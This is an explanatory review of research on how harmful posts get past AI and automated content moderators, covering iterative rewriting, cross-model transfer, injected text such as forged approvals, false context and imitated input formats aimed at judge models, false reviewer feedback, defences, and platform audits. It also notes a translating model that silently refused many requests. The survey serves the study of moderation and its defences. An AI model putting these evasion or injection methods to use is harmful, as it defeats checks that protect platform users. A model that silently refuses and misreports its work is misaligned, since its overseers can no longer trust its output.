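A language model rates whether each rewrite has kept the original meaning, so the team checked its ratings against human judgement. They sampled 520 final rewrites from 13 moderators, aiming for equal numbers above and below the threshold for success, and kept the 438 that had passed moderation. Two people labelled each one and a supervisor made the final decision.

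| Comparison model's rating | Passing rewrites | People judged harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 272 | 228 | 83.8% |
| Below 3 | 166 | 128 | 77.1% |
| All | 438 | 356 | 81.3% |

People still recognised the harmful meaning in most of the rewrites, so the moderators hadn't just passed text that had become harmless. But the comparison model's ratings were a poor guide to which rewrites had kept their meaning. The share that people judged harmful was only 7 points higher above the threshold than below it. (The counts also don't quite fit the description of the sample, since half of 520 is 260, not 272.)

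Jian and colleagues go too far in calling their evasion rates a conservative lower bound. They reason that the comparison model rejected many rewrites that people considered harmful, but it also accepted some that people considered harmless, which inflates the rates. If the shares in the table apply to the seven leading models, people would confirm 83.8% of the 80.3% of rewrites that counted as successes, or 67.3% of all rewrites. The other 19.7% failed because the moderator blocked them or their rating was too low. People would judge 77.1% of these harmful, which would add 15.2 points if the moderators had passed them all. The human-confirmed evasion rate would therefore lie between about 67% and 82%, and would reach 80.3% only if the moderators had passed nearly all the failed rewrites. Even 67% is far above the 38.4% for the original texts.

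Another problem is that the comparison model was given the original text along with the rewrite. Its instructions for advertising allow a rating of 3 when a reader needs considerable reasoning to work out the contact details. The human labellers also had to decide whether a rewrite conveyed "the original harmful intent", which is easier for someone who already knows the intent. A stranger reading the post might not understand it. This matters more for a scam that has to attract new victims than for a drug dealer whose customers know what to look for.

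Earlier English-language tests confirm that rewrites need checking by hand. *HateBench* (2025) used software to alter hateful messages until detectors passed them, and Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. In one method, a language model paraphrased each message. When Becker and colleagues read ten of the paraphrases that had got past the Perspective detector, five no longer targeted the same group and four were no longer hateful. Passing a harmless paraphrase is the correct decision, so counting it as a miss would overstate how often detectors fail.

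### How many attempts does it take?

An ordinary user could submit 12 rewrites of a single text. Przybyła and colleagues note that platforms don't disclose their posting limits, but estimate them at 10 to 100 posts a day. EvoHarmBench's strategies, however, draw on verdicts for a whole group of texts. Each group has about 22, so 12 rounds produce at least 260 verdicts, which would take one account several days and might attract attention. OpenWeb, for example, allows one edit per warned comment and lets publishers suspend people who repeatedly submit a rejected comment.

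Limiting the number of attempts can make a large difference. Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 attempts per text against classifiers that detect misinformation. Against one widely used type of classifier, their more careful method changed the verdict on 44% of short factual claims but only 14% of Twitter threads, which averaged 320 words. Two older methods, which need many more attempts on long texts, failed on every news article. The classifier also returned a numerical score after each attempt. Users normally see only a rejection, which gives them less guidance, so real users might succeed less often.

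Becker and colleagues set no such limit, and most of their methods needed more than 100 queries per message. They tested OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and an academic classifier on messages that all three were supposed to catch before any changes were made. OpenAI's newer moderation model was about 5 points harder to evade than its predecessor. But even the least effective method, which alters individual letters, got 67% of a fresh sample past the newer model. In a small manual check, 80% of this method's successful rewrites were as hateful as the originals.

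The replication by Becker and colleagues also exposed a flaw in the original test. For OpenAI's older model, *HateBench* used a much lower threshold to select its 120 messages than to score the results, so six of them counted as evasions before anyone had altered them. When Becker and colleagues drew a new sample with matching thresholds, evasion rates fell by 6 points on average. The main finding held, but the error is as large as the apparent improvement between OpenAI's two models.

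### Rewrites that also pass another moderator

A writer can practise on one model to deceive a platform that uses another. Jian and colleagues submitted 1,000 final rewrites made against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, unchanged, to the other two models. Between 48.7% and 55.4% passed with their harmful meaning intact.

Some of these misses would have happened anyway, since the models had missed between 32% and 37% of the original texts. Rewrites made against another model raised the miss rate by 14 to 21 percentage points above that baseline, compared with 36 to 41 for rewrites made against the target itself. A little under half of the effect carried over from one developer's model to another's, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses but not all. A second moderator from a different developer would probably catch some of what the first one misses, though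 the team doesn't report how many rewrites passed both.

Becker and colleagues studied a more deliberate form of transfer, in which someone trains a small model to imitate a moderator's verdicts and then tests altered messages on the imitation. Their imitations matched the real detector's verdicts on 92% to 95% of new texts. Many of the messages that the researchers altered to get past an imitation also got past the real detector. Once the imitation is trained, this testing requires few or no queries to the real service, so limits on posting offer less protection. With little training data, the technique worked much less well against OpenAI's newer model than against the other two detectors.

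### Training on ordinary moderation data

Jian and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning makes small models more robust. They trained three such models on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half harmful and half harmless, covering the same five kinds of violation.

| Model | Evasion rate before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
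| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved after fine-tuning, mainly on pornography, where its evasion rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. The team doesn't report how many of the original texts the small models missed. Fine-tuning may have helped them catch those texts, and they may have been missing most of them before any rewriting. The experiment shows only that fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples gave little protection against repeated rewriting.

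Training moderator models on deliberately disguised content might work better. The Alibaba team behind EvoHarmBench has some stake in that idea, because it also develops a moderator model trained this way. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) reports an F1 score of 78.2% on content safety for the model's 32-billion-parameter version, compared with 72.2% for GPT-5.4. But the team did not include its own model among the 13 it put through the rewriting process. Research on prompt attacks gives some reason for caution. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* finds that training on attacks remains brittle when the examples cover too few strategies.

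## Tests in which the content tries to influence the verdict

A writer can leave harmful content undisguised and add text meant to change the moderator's verdict, such as a false claim that the platform has already approved the post. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported such text on a web page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 messages, hidden from human visitors, for any AI system that reviewed the advert. The page shows that scammers are trying this method, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which it has worked on a real ad reviewer.

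### Why the policy doesn't fully control the model

A moderator model, unlike a keyword list, can follow instructions in the post it is judging, because it receives the policy and the post as a single text. The operator can label the two parts, but the model processes the labels as tokens in that same text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can send a database its commands and a user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

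*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of models that grade or check other text, cites tests in which a combination of tricks succeeded every time against three older, small models. It also reports that changing the prompt template alone could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Results from older models or different prompts are therefore a poor guide to how well a current moderator will resist such tricks.

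### Eight systems, four tasks

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, gave eight systems the same manipulated content under the same policy, in 64,478 calls. Five were general language models acting as judges: GLM 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Two were guard models from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, which looks only for attacks on AI systems. The eighth was TypeSafe AI's Jev, which writes no text and instead returns a probability for each possible answer to questions the operator sets in advance.

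The four tasks were screening requests to a chatbot, spotting instructions that an attacker had planted in data fetched by an AI agent, choosing the agent's next action, and detecting phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Each condition used 100 cases. The guard models were tested only on the tasks that suited their single-label output.

The success rate of a manipulation is the share of harmful items that passed with the added text, counting only items the system had flagged without it. This restriction matters for phishing, because Jev flagged only 62 of the 100 original emails and Llama Guard 3 flagged only 52.

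### How often a judge changes its mind unprompted

Li and colleagues sent 200 chatbot requests and 200 emails, unaltered, to each judge twice more to measure how often verdicts change on identical text. The five language-model judges changed 4.8% to 8.6% of their decisions on requests and 1.5% to 5.2% on emails. (The paper's summary gives 4.0% to 8.6%, which leaves out the lowest email figures.) Jev changed 1% of its decisions on requests and none on emails. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early research on such systems, cites two other studies in which Jev changed about 1% of its answers.

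If an added sentence gets 5% of harmful requests past a judge that changes 8% of its decisions even without it, the sentence may have had no effect. The same 5% against Jev would be hard to explain by chance.

The comparison is rough because the success rate counts only harmful items that go from flagged to passed, while the repeat test counts every change of decision, including changes on harmless items and changes from automatic blocking to human review. A closer control would be the share of flagged harmful items that pass on a second, identical try.

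### Which kinds of influence worked

| Kind of influence | Task | Jev | GPT and GLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and false justifications | Chatbot requests | 0–1% | up to 6% |
| Translation into Chinese | Chatbot requests | 8–14% | 8–14% |
| Forged approvals | Chatbot requests | 0% | up to 9% |
| Two forged approvals together | Phishing | 29% | 8–33% |
| False statement of context | Phishing | 0% | 0–28% |
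| Asking only for a general explanation | Chatbot requests | 9% | 15–56% |

Plain commands had very little effect, and the bluntest one, to ignore the question, got no content past any judge. A false justification had a 6% effect on GPT-6 Astra, which Li and colleagues call small but real because its confidence interval excludes zero. But GPT-6 Astra changed 7.5% of its decisions on requests with no added text, so by their own standard the 6% could be noise.

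Commands can even backfire. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested models that grade answers rather than moderate content. When an answer included a note to the evaluator, the accuracy of Anthropic's Haiku model rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because Haiku treated the note as evidence against the answer. Fake citations, which look like evidence and contain no commands, changed about 30% of each text-writing judge's verdicts.

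Translation and encodings, which change a request's tokens, also had small effects. Chinese versions of the harmful requests got past all six judges at similar rates once Li and colleagues had completed the translations. In the first run, only 8% had passed Jev, compared with 23% to 38% for the other judges, but Li and colleagues then found that the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests. Replacing letters with digits got requests past Jev 9% of the time, a standard computer encoding did so 10% of the time, and look-alike letters never did.

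At most 5% of requests got through when buried in harmless text. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the team meant to include requests near Jev's threshold but ended up with ones far from it.

Forged approvals failed against Jev on chatbot requests but got some phishing emails past it. One kind of forged approval got 19% of the 62 emails Jev had flagged through, another got 24% through, and the two combined got 29% through. Because the sample is small, the 95% range for the combined figure is 18% to 40%. The same combination got through 33% of the emails flagged by GPT-6 Astra and 28% of those flagged by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 11% of those flagged by the three GLM judges. Claims that stated a verdict on the email worked much better than claims that only invoked someone's authority.

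The largest effect was on a guard model, Llama Guard 3, which missed 62% of the phishing it had caught after a single false statement about the email's context was added. Noise can't explain this, because the model always gave the same answer when it received the same email again. A similar statement raised the share of planted instructions that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%. Developers trained both models for safety work, but what they trained each one to detect evidently matters more than the label "guard".

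### Clear rules and overall judgments

Li and colleagues suggest that judges are more robust when they have a clear rule to check. For example, a judge can check whether a request for help with a crime matches a listed hazard. But no single feature makes an email phishing, so the judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, and may treat a claimed earlier verdict as more evidence.

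A second study of Jev, *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026), found a similar pattern with a different method. Wang, Chi and Jiang used software to write comments that argued for a wrong answer without adding facts, and kept the comments that moved Jev furthest. These reversed 66% of Jev's correct answers to questions that required an overall judgment of a long story, 22% of its answers to yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and 19% of its ratings of film reviews. A separate model checked the 75 successful attempts and confirmed that 65 broke none of the study's rules. Li and colleagues cite *JevAdvBench* (2026), in which an unsupported opinion alone changed 12.1% of Jev's decisions.

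The explanation is plausible but not yet well tested. It is based on one set of English phishing emails, and the GLM judges were nearly as robust on those emails as on requests.

The tasks also differ in their number of questions and their thresholds. A message passes the request screen only if it scores below 0.35 on each of four yes-or-no questions, while a phishing email passes if it scores below 0.5 on a single question. Jev was already missing 38% of the phishing, so many of the emails it did catch may have scored only slightly above the threshold. Part of the difference in results between the tasks could therefore come from these settings, which an operator can change.

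### When letting a message through may be correct

The biggest effect on the GPT judges came from an added sentence that left the harmful request unchanged but asked the chatbot only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. GPT-6 Astra then passed 56% of the requests it had flagged before, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54%, compared with 9% for Jev. This may not be a failure, because the added sentence changed what the chatbot was being asked to do.

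One question in the policy is how much harm would result if the chatbot complied. A general explanation would probably do little harm, so a judge that passed the message may have answered correctly. Jev seems to have scored the harmful request inside the message instead of the answer the chatbot was asked to give. This strictness makes Jev look more robust here, but it may also explain why Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the other judges.

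The sentence asked for an explanation and gave a reason for asking, so Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately. On the language-model judges, the request alone succeeded 32% to 57% of the time. The reason alone did almost nothing, and adding it to the request weakened the effect on all three GLM judges. On Jev, neither part worked without the other.

Passing a request was a mistake if the chatbot would have replied with the method as well as the reasons, but not if it would have given only the reasons. Li and colleagues didn't record the replies.

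Seven requests got all the way through, and Jev's confidence in its severity score was below 0.7 for each one. An operator that sends uncertain verdicts to people would have caught all seven. The other judges could only give a written estimate of their confidence, so the team checked only Jev's confidence.

### Why public posts are different

A public post does its damage when people read it, whereas a harmful request to a chatbot does most of its damage through the reply, which the chatbot can still refuse to give. Adding a claim of approval to a threat doesn't make it less threatening, so a moderator that passes it has made a mistake.

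A user's explanation in a post can be a legitimate reason to leave it up. Someone may repeat a slur to report abuse, or quote a threat from a film. A moderator that ignored all such explanations would remove many harmless posts.

The rules vary too. One dataset in Mazzoni and Failla's comparison pairs two Reddit comments from the same discussion, one of which breaks a particular community's rule. Another divides Facebook's hate-speech policy into 41 categories. Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several of these settings, but the posts weren't written to influence its verdict. Many moderation decisions require weighing context, so Li and colleagues' phishing results may be a better guide to public posts than their results on chatbot requests, though nobody has yet run their comparison on posts.

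The closest test on real posts used influence from outside the post. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify posts from two hate-speech datasets. They then sent each model false feedback, supposedly from a human reviewer, that argued for the wrong label, and asked it to judge the post again. On a platform, similar pressure could come from an appeal or a careless reviewer.

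On the first dataset, the most damaging feedback cut GPT-5.1's accuracy from 84% to 63% and Gemini 2.5's from 85% to 44%. The models' accuracy without pressure was almost equal, so it did little to predict how they would respond to pressure.

Most of the models were easier to manipulate into flagging harmless posts than into approving hateful ones. On the second dataset, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 77% to 45% on harmless posts and from 76% to 61% on hateful ones. A campaign of false reports could exploit this to get someone else's posts removed.

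In a follow-up, Lu and colleagues sent a neutral request to reconsider after the first false argument. Accuracy didn't recover, and GPT-5.1's fell by a further 9% to 14%. Some models may treat any request to reconsider as a hint that they were wrong, but the test can't show whether they do, because the neutral request always came after a false argument. Defensive instructions reduced the harm from false feedback but didn't remove it.

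### Trying to separate the policy from the content

Marking where the policy ends and the content begins helps defend against simple commands. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of instructions planted on real web pages, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and less often when the input kept the page's structure.

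Content that imitates a moderator's own input format can get past it far more often than content that gives it plain instructions. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) tested both on five guard models. Plain instructions cleared at most 7% of flagged items on four of the guards and 20% on the fifth. Imitations of each guard's format, which Kanwat had chosen before the final test, cleared 72% to 100%. The guard appears to judge the wrong piece of text, so the content doesn't have to persuade it of anything.

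One of the five guards received its policy in a separate system message, which the content could not enter. The imitation still got that guard to clear 72% of the items it had flagged. Special boundary markers also failed when Kanwat added them to a guard without training it to use them. The success rate was 77% with the markers and 75% without.

Training worked much better. Kanwat trained the guard to score a whole text at least as high as its most harmful part, which cut the success rate from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6% on new imitations. But an adaptive search with access to the guard's scores still got 47 of 50 harmful items through, and 34 of 50 when the trained guard also had boundary markers.

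After the training, another model, Llama Guard 3, wrongly flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that contained such an imitation, up from 2.4%. People who write about AI security would presumably see more of their posts removed.

Another option is to ask separately whether the content contains instructions for an AI system. In Li and colleagues' test of planted instructions, Jev and the five language-model judges caught 95% to 98% of them with no false alarms. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built for this kind of work, caught 64%. The harmless examples contained ordinary filler text, though, so the test doesn't show how often a judge would flag a forum post that merely discusses such instructions.

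### Deciding again without the untrusted text

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on recognising manipulation. Their Provenance Gate uses the source of each piece of text. Suppose a moderator flags a post as a threat, and several replies then argue that it is a joke. The gate removes the replies, asks the model to decide again, and uses that verdict:

final verdict = D(record + additions from authorised sources).

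D is the model's decision, and the record here is the post. The replies can't affect the result because they aren't part of the input. If they would have changed the model's verdict, the gate can report the attempt, which takes at most one extra query.

The gate blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev when the researchers replayed them. Four defences that relied on instructions or markers in the prompt blocked between 41% and 57%. When the attacking software could adapt to those four, they reduced its successes by only 24% to 38%.

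The guarantee depends on correct source labels and a model that gives the same answer to the same input. The gate also ignores correct replies, so if the post really is a joke, someone with the authority to change the verdict has to confirm it.

A platform could use the same principle against forged approvals by storing genuine approvals in its own database, which the post's author can't edit, and never accepting one from the text of the post. But the moderator would still read the forged approval and might give it some weight.

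The gate can't solve that problem, because the system has to read the post to judge it. For cases like this, David C recommends limiting the damage a deceived model can do and logging its inputs and outputs. Attackers usually need several tries to get their wording right, so failed attempts can give an operator early warning.

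## What studies of working platforms show

The tests described so far gave content straight to a model and recorded its verdict. On a working platform, whether a harmful post stays up also depends on the filters around the model, its operator's settings, and the users and human moderators who may notice what the software missed. Outsiders can't observe most of this, but they can send prepared messages through the live system, collect harmful posts that are still online, or read the figures that platforms publish.

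### How researchers audited Twitch without exposing viewers

On Twitch, a live-streaming service, viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, a tool that holds suspicious messages until the streamer or another moderator approves or rejects them. It has separate filters for different kinds of content, such as misogyny or racism, and five levels of strictness.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited Twitch's AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025. They first surveyed the 43 largest platforms that host users' content, looking for one that had its own machine-learning moderation tools and let them post hate speech without anyone else seeing it. They chose Twitch because a stream without tags is private in practice and streamers can find out which filter stopped a message.

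The team opened its own streams and ran three programs. The first posted the test messages in the chat at a pace Twitch allows, the second acted as a viewer and recorded every message that appeared, and the third collected the messages AutoMod had held back, along with the reasons. Some messages appeared in neither record. Most of those contained particular slurs, so the team suspects that a platform-wide filter removed them before AutoMod checked them. The team needed 30 accounts to finish because Twitch kept banning them.

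The messages came from four public datasets with more than 107,000 comments in total. Resending some of them under different settings brought the number sent to about 300,000. The table gives the main results with all discrimination filters set to their strictest level.

| Source of the messages | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC: real social media posts | 81% | 9% |
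| DynaHate: written to fool hate detectors | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen: generated by software, mostly without slurs | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus: real posts with indirect hate | 94% | 3% |
| All messages | 78% | 16% |

The totals depend heavily on which datasets the team chose. On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged 41% of both hateful and harmless messages, so its flags did not help tell them apart. On ToxiGen, it let nearly every message through.

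SBIC is probably the best guide to how AutoMod handles ordinary posts. The audit counted SBIC posts as hateful only if every annotator had called them offensive, and AutoMod still missed four in five of them. But the posts came from other sites, and many streams have human moderators who can remove a message after AutoMod passes it. The audit therefore measures how Twitch's software handled these messages, not how much hate viewers saw.

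Once a filter was on, raising its level improved performance by only about 1%, so a streamer couldn't have solved the problem by choosing a stricter setting.

### Slurs, harmless speech and small spelling changes

AutoMod seems to have judged messages largely by their words. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. The team took 110 missed messages that had no slurs and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

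Judging by words also leads to false alarms. Twitch's guidelines let people use sensitive terms in an empowering way when the intent is clear. To test whether AutoMod followed this rule, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, including educational and supportive ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

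The 9% false-alarm rate for harmless SBIC posts is a better estimate for ordinary chat than these rates, because the team picked phrases that were likely to cause trouble. The result does show that AutoMod took little account of the sentence around a sensitive phrase. A streamer can set AutoMod to allow the phrase, but then messages that use it as an insult also get through.

The test most relevant to disguised content used 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod blocked in their original form. GPT-4o made six kinds of small changes to them, such as adding punctuation or altering the spelling. With some kinds of change, AutoMod blocked only 2 of the 50 phrases (4%). Because it had blocked all the originals, these misses cannot come from a general failure to recognise the phrases as violations.

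Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, since no verdict changed when the researchers sent messages in a different order. But the 4% figure is for the most effective changes, not the average of all six, and short phrases give a filter less information than whole messages do. AutoMod also did much better on some very common slurs, which it recognised after every kind of change except one, perhaps because Twitch had prepared for variants of those words.

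Coded messages often make sense only in context, so it also matters whether a moderator considers the rest of the conversation. Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful posts, and AutoMod blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless posts, so they concluded that AutoMod does not consider the conversation. They may well be right, but the test is weak evidence because unrelated harmless posts would give even a context-aware moderator no reason to change its decisions.

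Shukla and colleagues' audit provides strong evidence about one widely used filter, Twitch's AutoMod, in early 2025, but little evidence about how well a language model in the same position would cope with altered spelling. They describe AutoMod only as a machine-learning tool, and its dependence on particular words makes it more like older classifiers and word lists than a language model applying a written policy. When they gave leading language models Twitch's guidelines and had them judge hate speech, the models caught more of it than AutoMod did. Twitch may have improved AutoMod since then, as the team told the company about the problems before publishing.

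### Far-right codes under one TikTok video

An audit can test only the disguises that researchers already know about. To discover new ones, somebody has to read what people are posting.

Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe studied a single TikTok video in *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, published in November 2025 on the blog of VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism. The Daily Mail had posted the video in January 2025. It showed Elon Musk's speech at President Trump's inauguration, including a gesture that set off a long public argument. By 26 January, the video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments.

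The two researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into four groups: praise for Musk, responses in various languages, comments that set "us" against "them", and far-right coded language. The coded comments used numbers to stand for Nazi slogans and conspiracy theories, and emoji to stand for flags, gestures and ethnic groups. Some commenters misspelled slogans, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to avoid removal. Others explained to newcomers how to use the codes. A moderator model would have had those explanations alongside the coded comments only if it received the whole thread.

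The study shows that these comments were public when the researchers collected them. It can't provide a miss rate because the researchers don't report how many coded comments there were or how many similar ones TikTok had already removed. Some of their interpretations are also uncertain. For example, they only tentatively suggest that a number next to a DNA emoji refers to white supremacy.

It's also unclear how much the codes helped comments evade moderation. Some of the comments contained Nazi slogans in plain words, and some accounts displayed swastikas or pictures of Hitler. If TikTok's moderation left those up, it may have left the coded comments up for the same reason, such as slow or light checking. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how long similar coded and plain comments stayed up.

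### Why a missing post doesn't prove that moderation worked

Some researchers check later which posts are still online. Geboers and Bösch (2025), in *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, did so with far-right TikTok posts from around the German state elections of September 2024. Much of the hate was in the sound. A post might combine a harmless picture with a cheerful pop song that people had come to associate with a racist chant, so a moderator that read only the caption would miss the hate.

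Geboers and Bösch found that TikTok had done little about the problematic posts even after several weeks. They couldn't measure exactly how little, because TikTok describes a missing post only as unavailable, and the person who posted it may have deleted it. TikTok publishes records of its moderation decisions, as EU law requires, but these records don't identify the posts, so the researchers couldn't use them to check whether TikTok had removed a missing post.

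A post that stays online may still have been moderated. TikTok made songs with hateful lyrics ineligible for its personalised feeds, but people could still find them through search. Counting these posts as either "passed" or "blocked" would hide that TikTok had recognised the songs and chosen a milder measure.

Platforms may also ban harmful accounts only after their content has been widely viewed. Geboers and Bösch cite a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, reported 50 far-right accounts to TikTok. TikTok banned 23 accounts in the institute's sample, but these had already collected at least 2 million views. A study that measured only the final outcome would count those bans as successes.

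Other work on TikTok suggests that coded far-right content is easy to find. In three days, the researchers Zibelnik and Ganslmeier identified more than 1,800 accounts spreading such codes in German, according to Worldcrunch. This count doesn't show what share of such accounts TikTok catches. A project by the Digital Methods Initiative (2025) on far-right live streams in Germany also concluded that coded language evades automated moderation.

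### What the EU reports say about coded emoji

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report the risks their services create and what they are doing about them. The European Commission and national regulators publish an annual overview, and the first appeared on 18 November 2025. The Commission's announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, lists "automated systems to detect emojis used as code for illegal activities online" among notable measures and gives the sale of illegal drugs as an example.

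The announcement doesn't name the platforms that use these systems, or say how many coded posts the systems catch or how often they flag someone who meant an emoji literally. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), the national regulators' joint body, explains in its second report that neither that report nor the first singles out any measure as good or best practice. Readers could still easily take emoji detection for a proven measure, partly because of how some national regulators presented it. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, put it at the forefront of the measures in *First report of the Digital Services Committee on monitoring systemic risks online*. Poland's regulator, UKE, described the measures in general as effective in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025).

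The second report covers the year to February 2026 and draws on risk assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines. It warns that people may use emoji and slang to trade restricted goods on social media. It also says that regional code words and symbols make hate speech harder to recognise, as do AI-generated images and videos whose makers disguise the message. Its lists of countermeasures include software that analyses text, images and behaviour and sends difficult cases to people, but they don't mention emoji detection. Platforms may still use it, since the lists contain only examples.

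Risk assessments and summaries of them describe possible harms, not recorded incidents. The European Board for Digital Services distinguishes between a risk of harm and harm that has occurred, and its report covers only the risks. The warning about emoji and restricted goods shows that providers know about the problem, but it does not show that any moderator missed a sale.

The companies' admissions are still informative, because companies have little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. Gript, an Irish news site that portrays the EU's work as a crackdown on emoji, quotes a risk assessment in which Meta acknowledges that people use coded language with emoji to avoid detection, and that such tactics "can make it challenging for technology to detect potential violations".

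### What platforms' own figures leave out

Platforms' transparency figures mostly count the content that the platforms acted on. One common figure is the share of removed posts that the platform found before any user reported them. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 drug adverts. Its software found 950 of them, and users reported the other 50. The platform can truthfully say that it found 95% of the adverts it removed.

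If another 1,000 adverts stayed online unnoticed, the platform missed half of all the drug adverts, and if 9,000 did, it missed 90%. The published figure would be 95% in both cases because it leaves out adverts that nobody found.

The better a harmful post is disguised, the less likely it is to appear in a platform's statistics. A person who receives a threat may report it, but someone who understands a coded drug advert may be a customer who doesn't want it removed. Because undetected posts aren't counted, a rise in removals could mean that the platform is catching a larger share of coded posts or that people are posting more of them.

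Meta states that its language models find 10% more violations than human reviewers. This comparison also leaves out the violations that both missed, so a disguise that fools both has no effect on it.

The EU's public database of moderation decisions also has no record of posts that moderators wrongly passed, because platforms submit a reason only when they restrict a post. The database publishes those reasons almost immediately. It includes decisions that platforms reversed after an appeal, which helps researchers study false alarms, but only among people who appealed.

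Estimating a miss rate for a working platform requires people to label a random sample of posts, including those the moderator passed. Majumdar and colleagues did this for Bluesky but didn't report separate results for disguised content.

Random sampling is also inefficient for rare content. If one post in 10,000 is a coded drug advert, a random sample of 1,000 posts has about a 90% chance of containing none. People labelling the sample could overlook a code they don't know, and would then record a miss as a correct decision.

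### Tracing a miss to a language model

The Chinese texts that Jian and colleagues collected for EvoHarmBench are clear examples of disguised content getting past live moderation. The collection contains only texts that moderation missed, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. It also leaves out disguised posts that no user reported.

These examples don't show that a language model made the mistakes. A smaller classifier may have approved some of the texts before they reached a language model. The TikTok researchers couldn't see which part of the system, if any, had judged the comments and videos they found.

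An investigator would need the platform's logs to attribute an incident to a moderator model. The logs would have to show that the model received the post, which version of the policy it had, and what verdict it returned. They should also show what the rest of the system did with that verdict, because a later mistake can look exactly like a failure of the model from outside. For example, a model might correctly flag a coded threat and send it to human reviewers, who then leave it up because they don't recognise the code.

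### Text hidden in emoji

None of these studies links a failure on a live platform to text hidden in an emoji. Shukla and colleagues altered visible text, Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe collected symbols that people could see, and the texts in EvoHarmBench were clear enough for users to report. The evidence that hidden text can get past detectors comes from Hackett and colleagues' tests of products that protect chatbots. Unit 42 found messages for AI reviewers hidden on a real web page, but found no confirmed case of such messages working.

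These methods would probably also miss any hidden text. A screenshot doesn't preserve invisible characters, so a researcher would have to save the underlying code points and search them.

The harm might also occur outside the platform. If another company's AI assistant read the post and followed the hidden instruction, the platform that approved the post might never learn of it. An operator can search its stored posts for long runs of invisible characters, but only if it kept the text exactly as users submitted it, because cleaning the text removes those characters.

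## How missed content makes a moderator a liability

An operator that knows only its moderator's average accuracy can badly underestimate the damage from missed posts. The average can hide a high miss rate on disguised content. It also doesn't measure how reviewers, other software and the people who write the posts respond to the moderator's verdicts.

### A million posts a day

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day. Of these, 1% are harmful, and 5% of the harmful posts are disguised. The moderator misses 10% of the plain harmful posts and 80% of the disguised ones, and wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless posts. These figures are assumptions, although the 1.5% matches the false-alarm rate in one of the image tests described earlier.

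| Posts | Number a day | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 9,500 | 950 missed |
| Harmful, disguised | 500 | 400 missed |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 14,850 wrongly flagged |

The moderator is right about 98.4% of the posts, but one that flagged nothing would be right about 99%. The miss rate is more useful. The moderator misses 13.5% of the harmful posts, or 1,350 of 10,000, but this average combines very different rates for disguised and undisguised posts. Disguised posts make up 5% of the harmful posts and 30% of the missed ones.

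The average also changes when people change how they write. If the disguised share rises from 5% to 20%, the platform misses 2,400 harmful posts a day instead of 1,350, even though the moderator hasn't changed. An operator that measured its miss rate a year ago may be relying on an outdated figure.

### False assurance from a "safe" verdict

A confident "safe" verdict keeps a post away from human reviewers unless somebody complains. Whether this is sensible depends on how much the verdict changes the odds that the post is harmful:

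odds after passing = odds before × miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate).

In the example, a "safe" verdict on a plain post multiplies the odds that it is harmful by 0.10 ÷ 0.985, or about a tenth. For a disguised post, the multiplier is 0.80 ÷ 0.985, or about four fifths. Both figures assume that the moderator wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless posts in either style. A "safe" verdict is therefore very weak evidence that a disguised post is harmless, but in the operator's records it looks the same as a well-founded one.

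Random spot checks would reveal the problem slowly. The platform passes 976,500 posts a day, 400 of which are disguised and harmful, so staff who checked 1,000 passed posts a day would come across one of these every two or three days.

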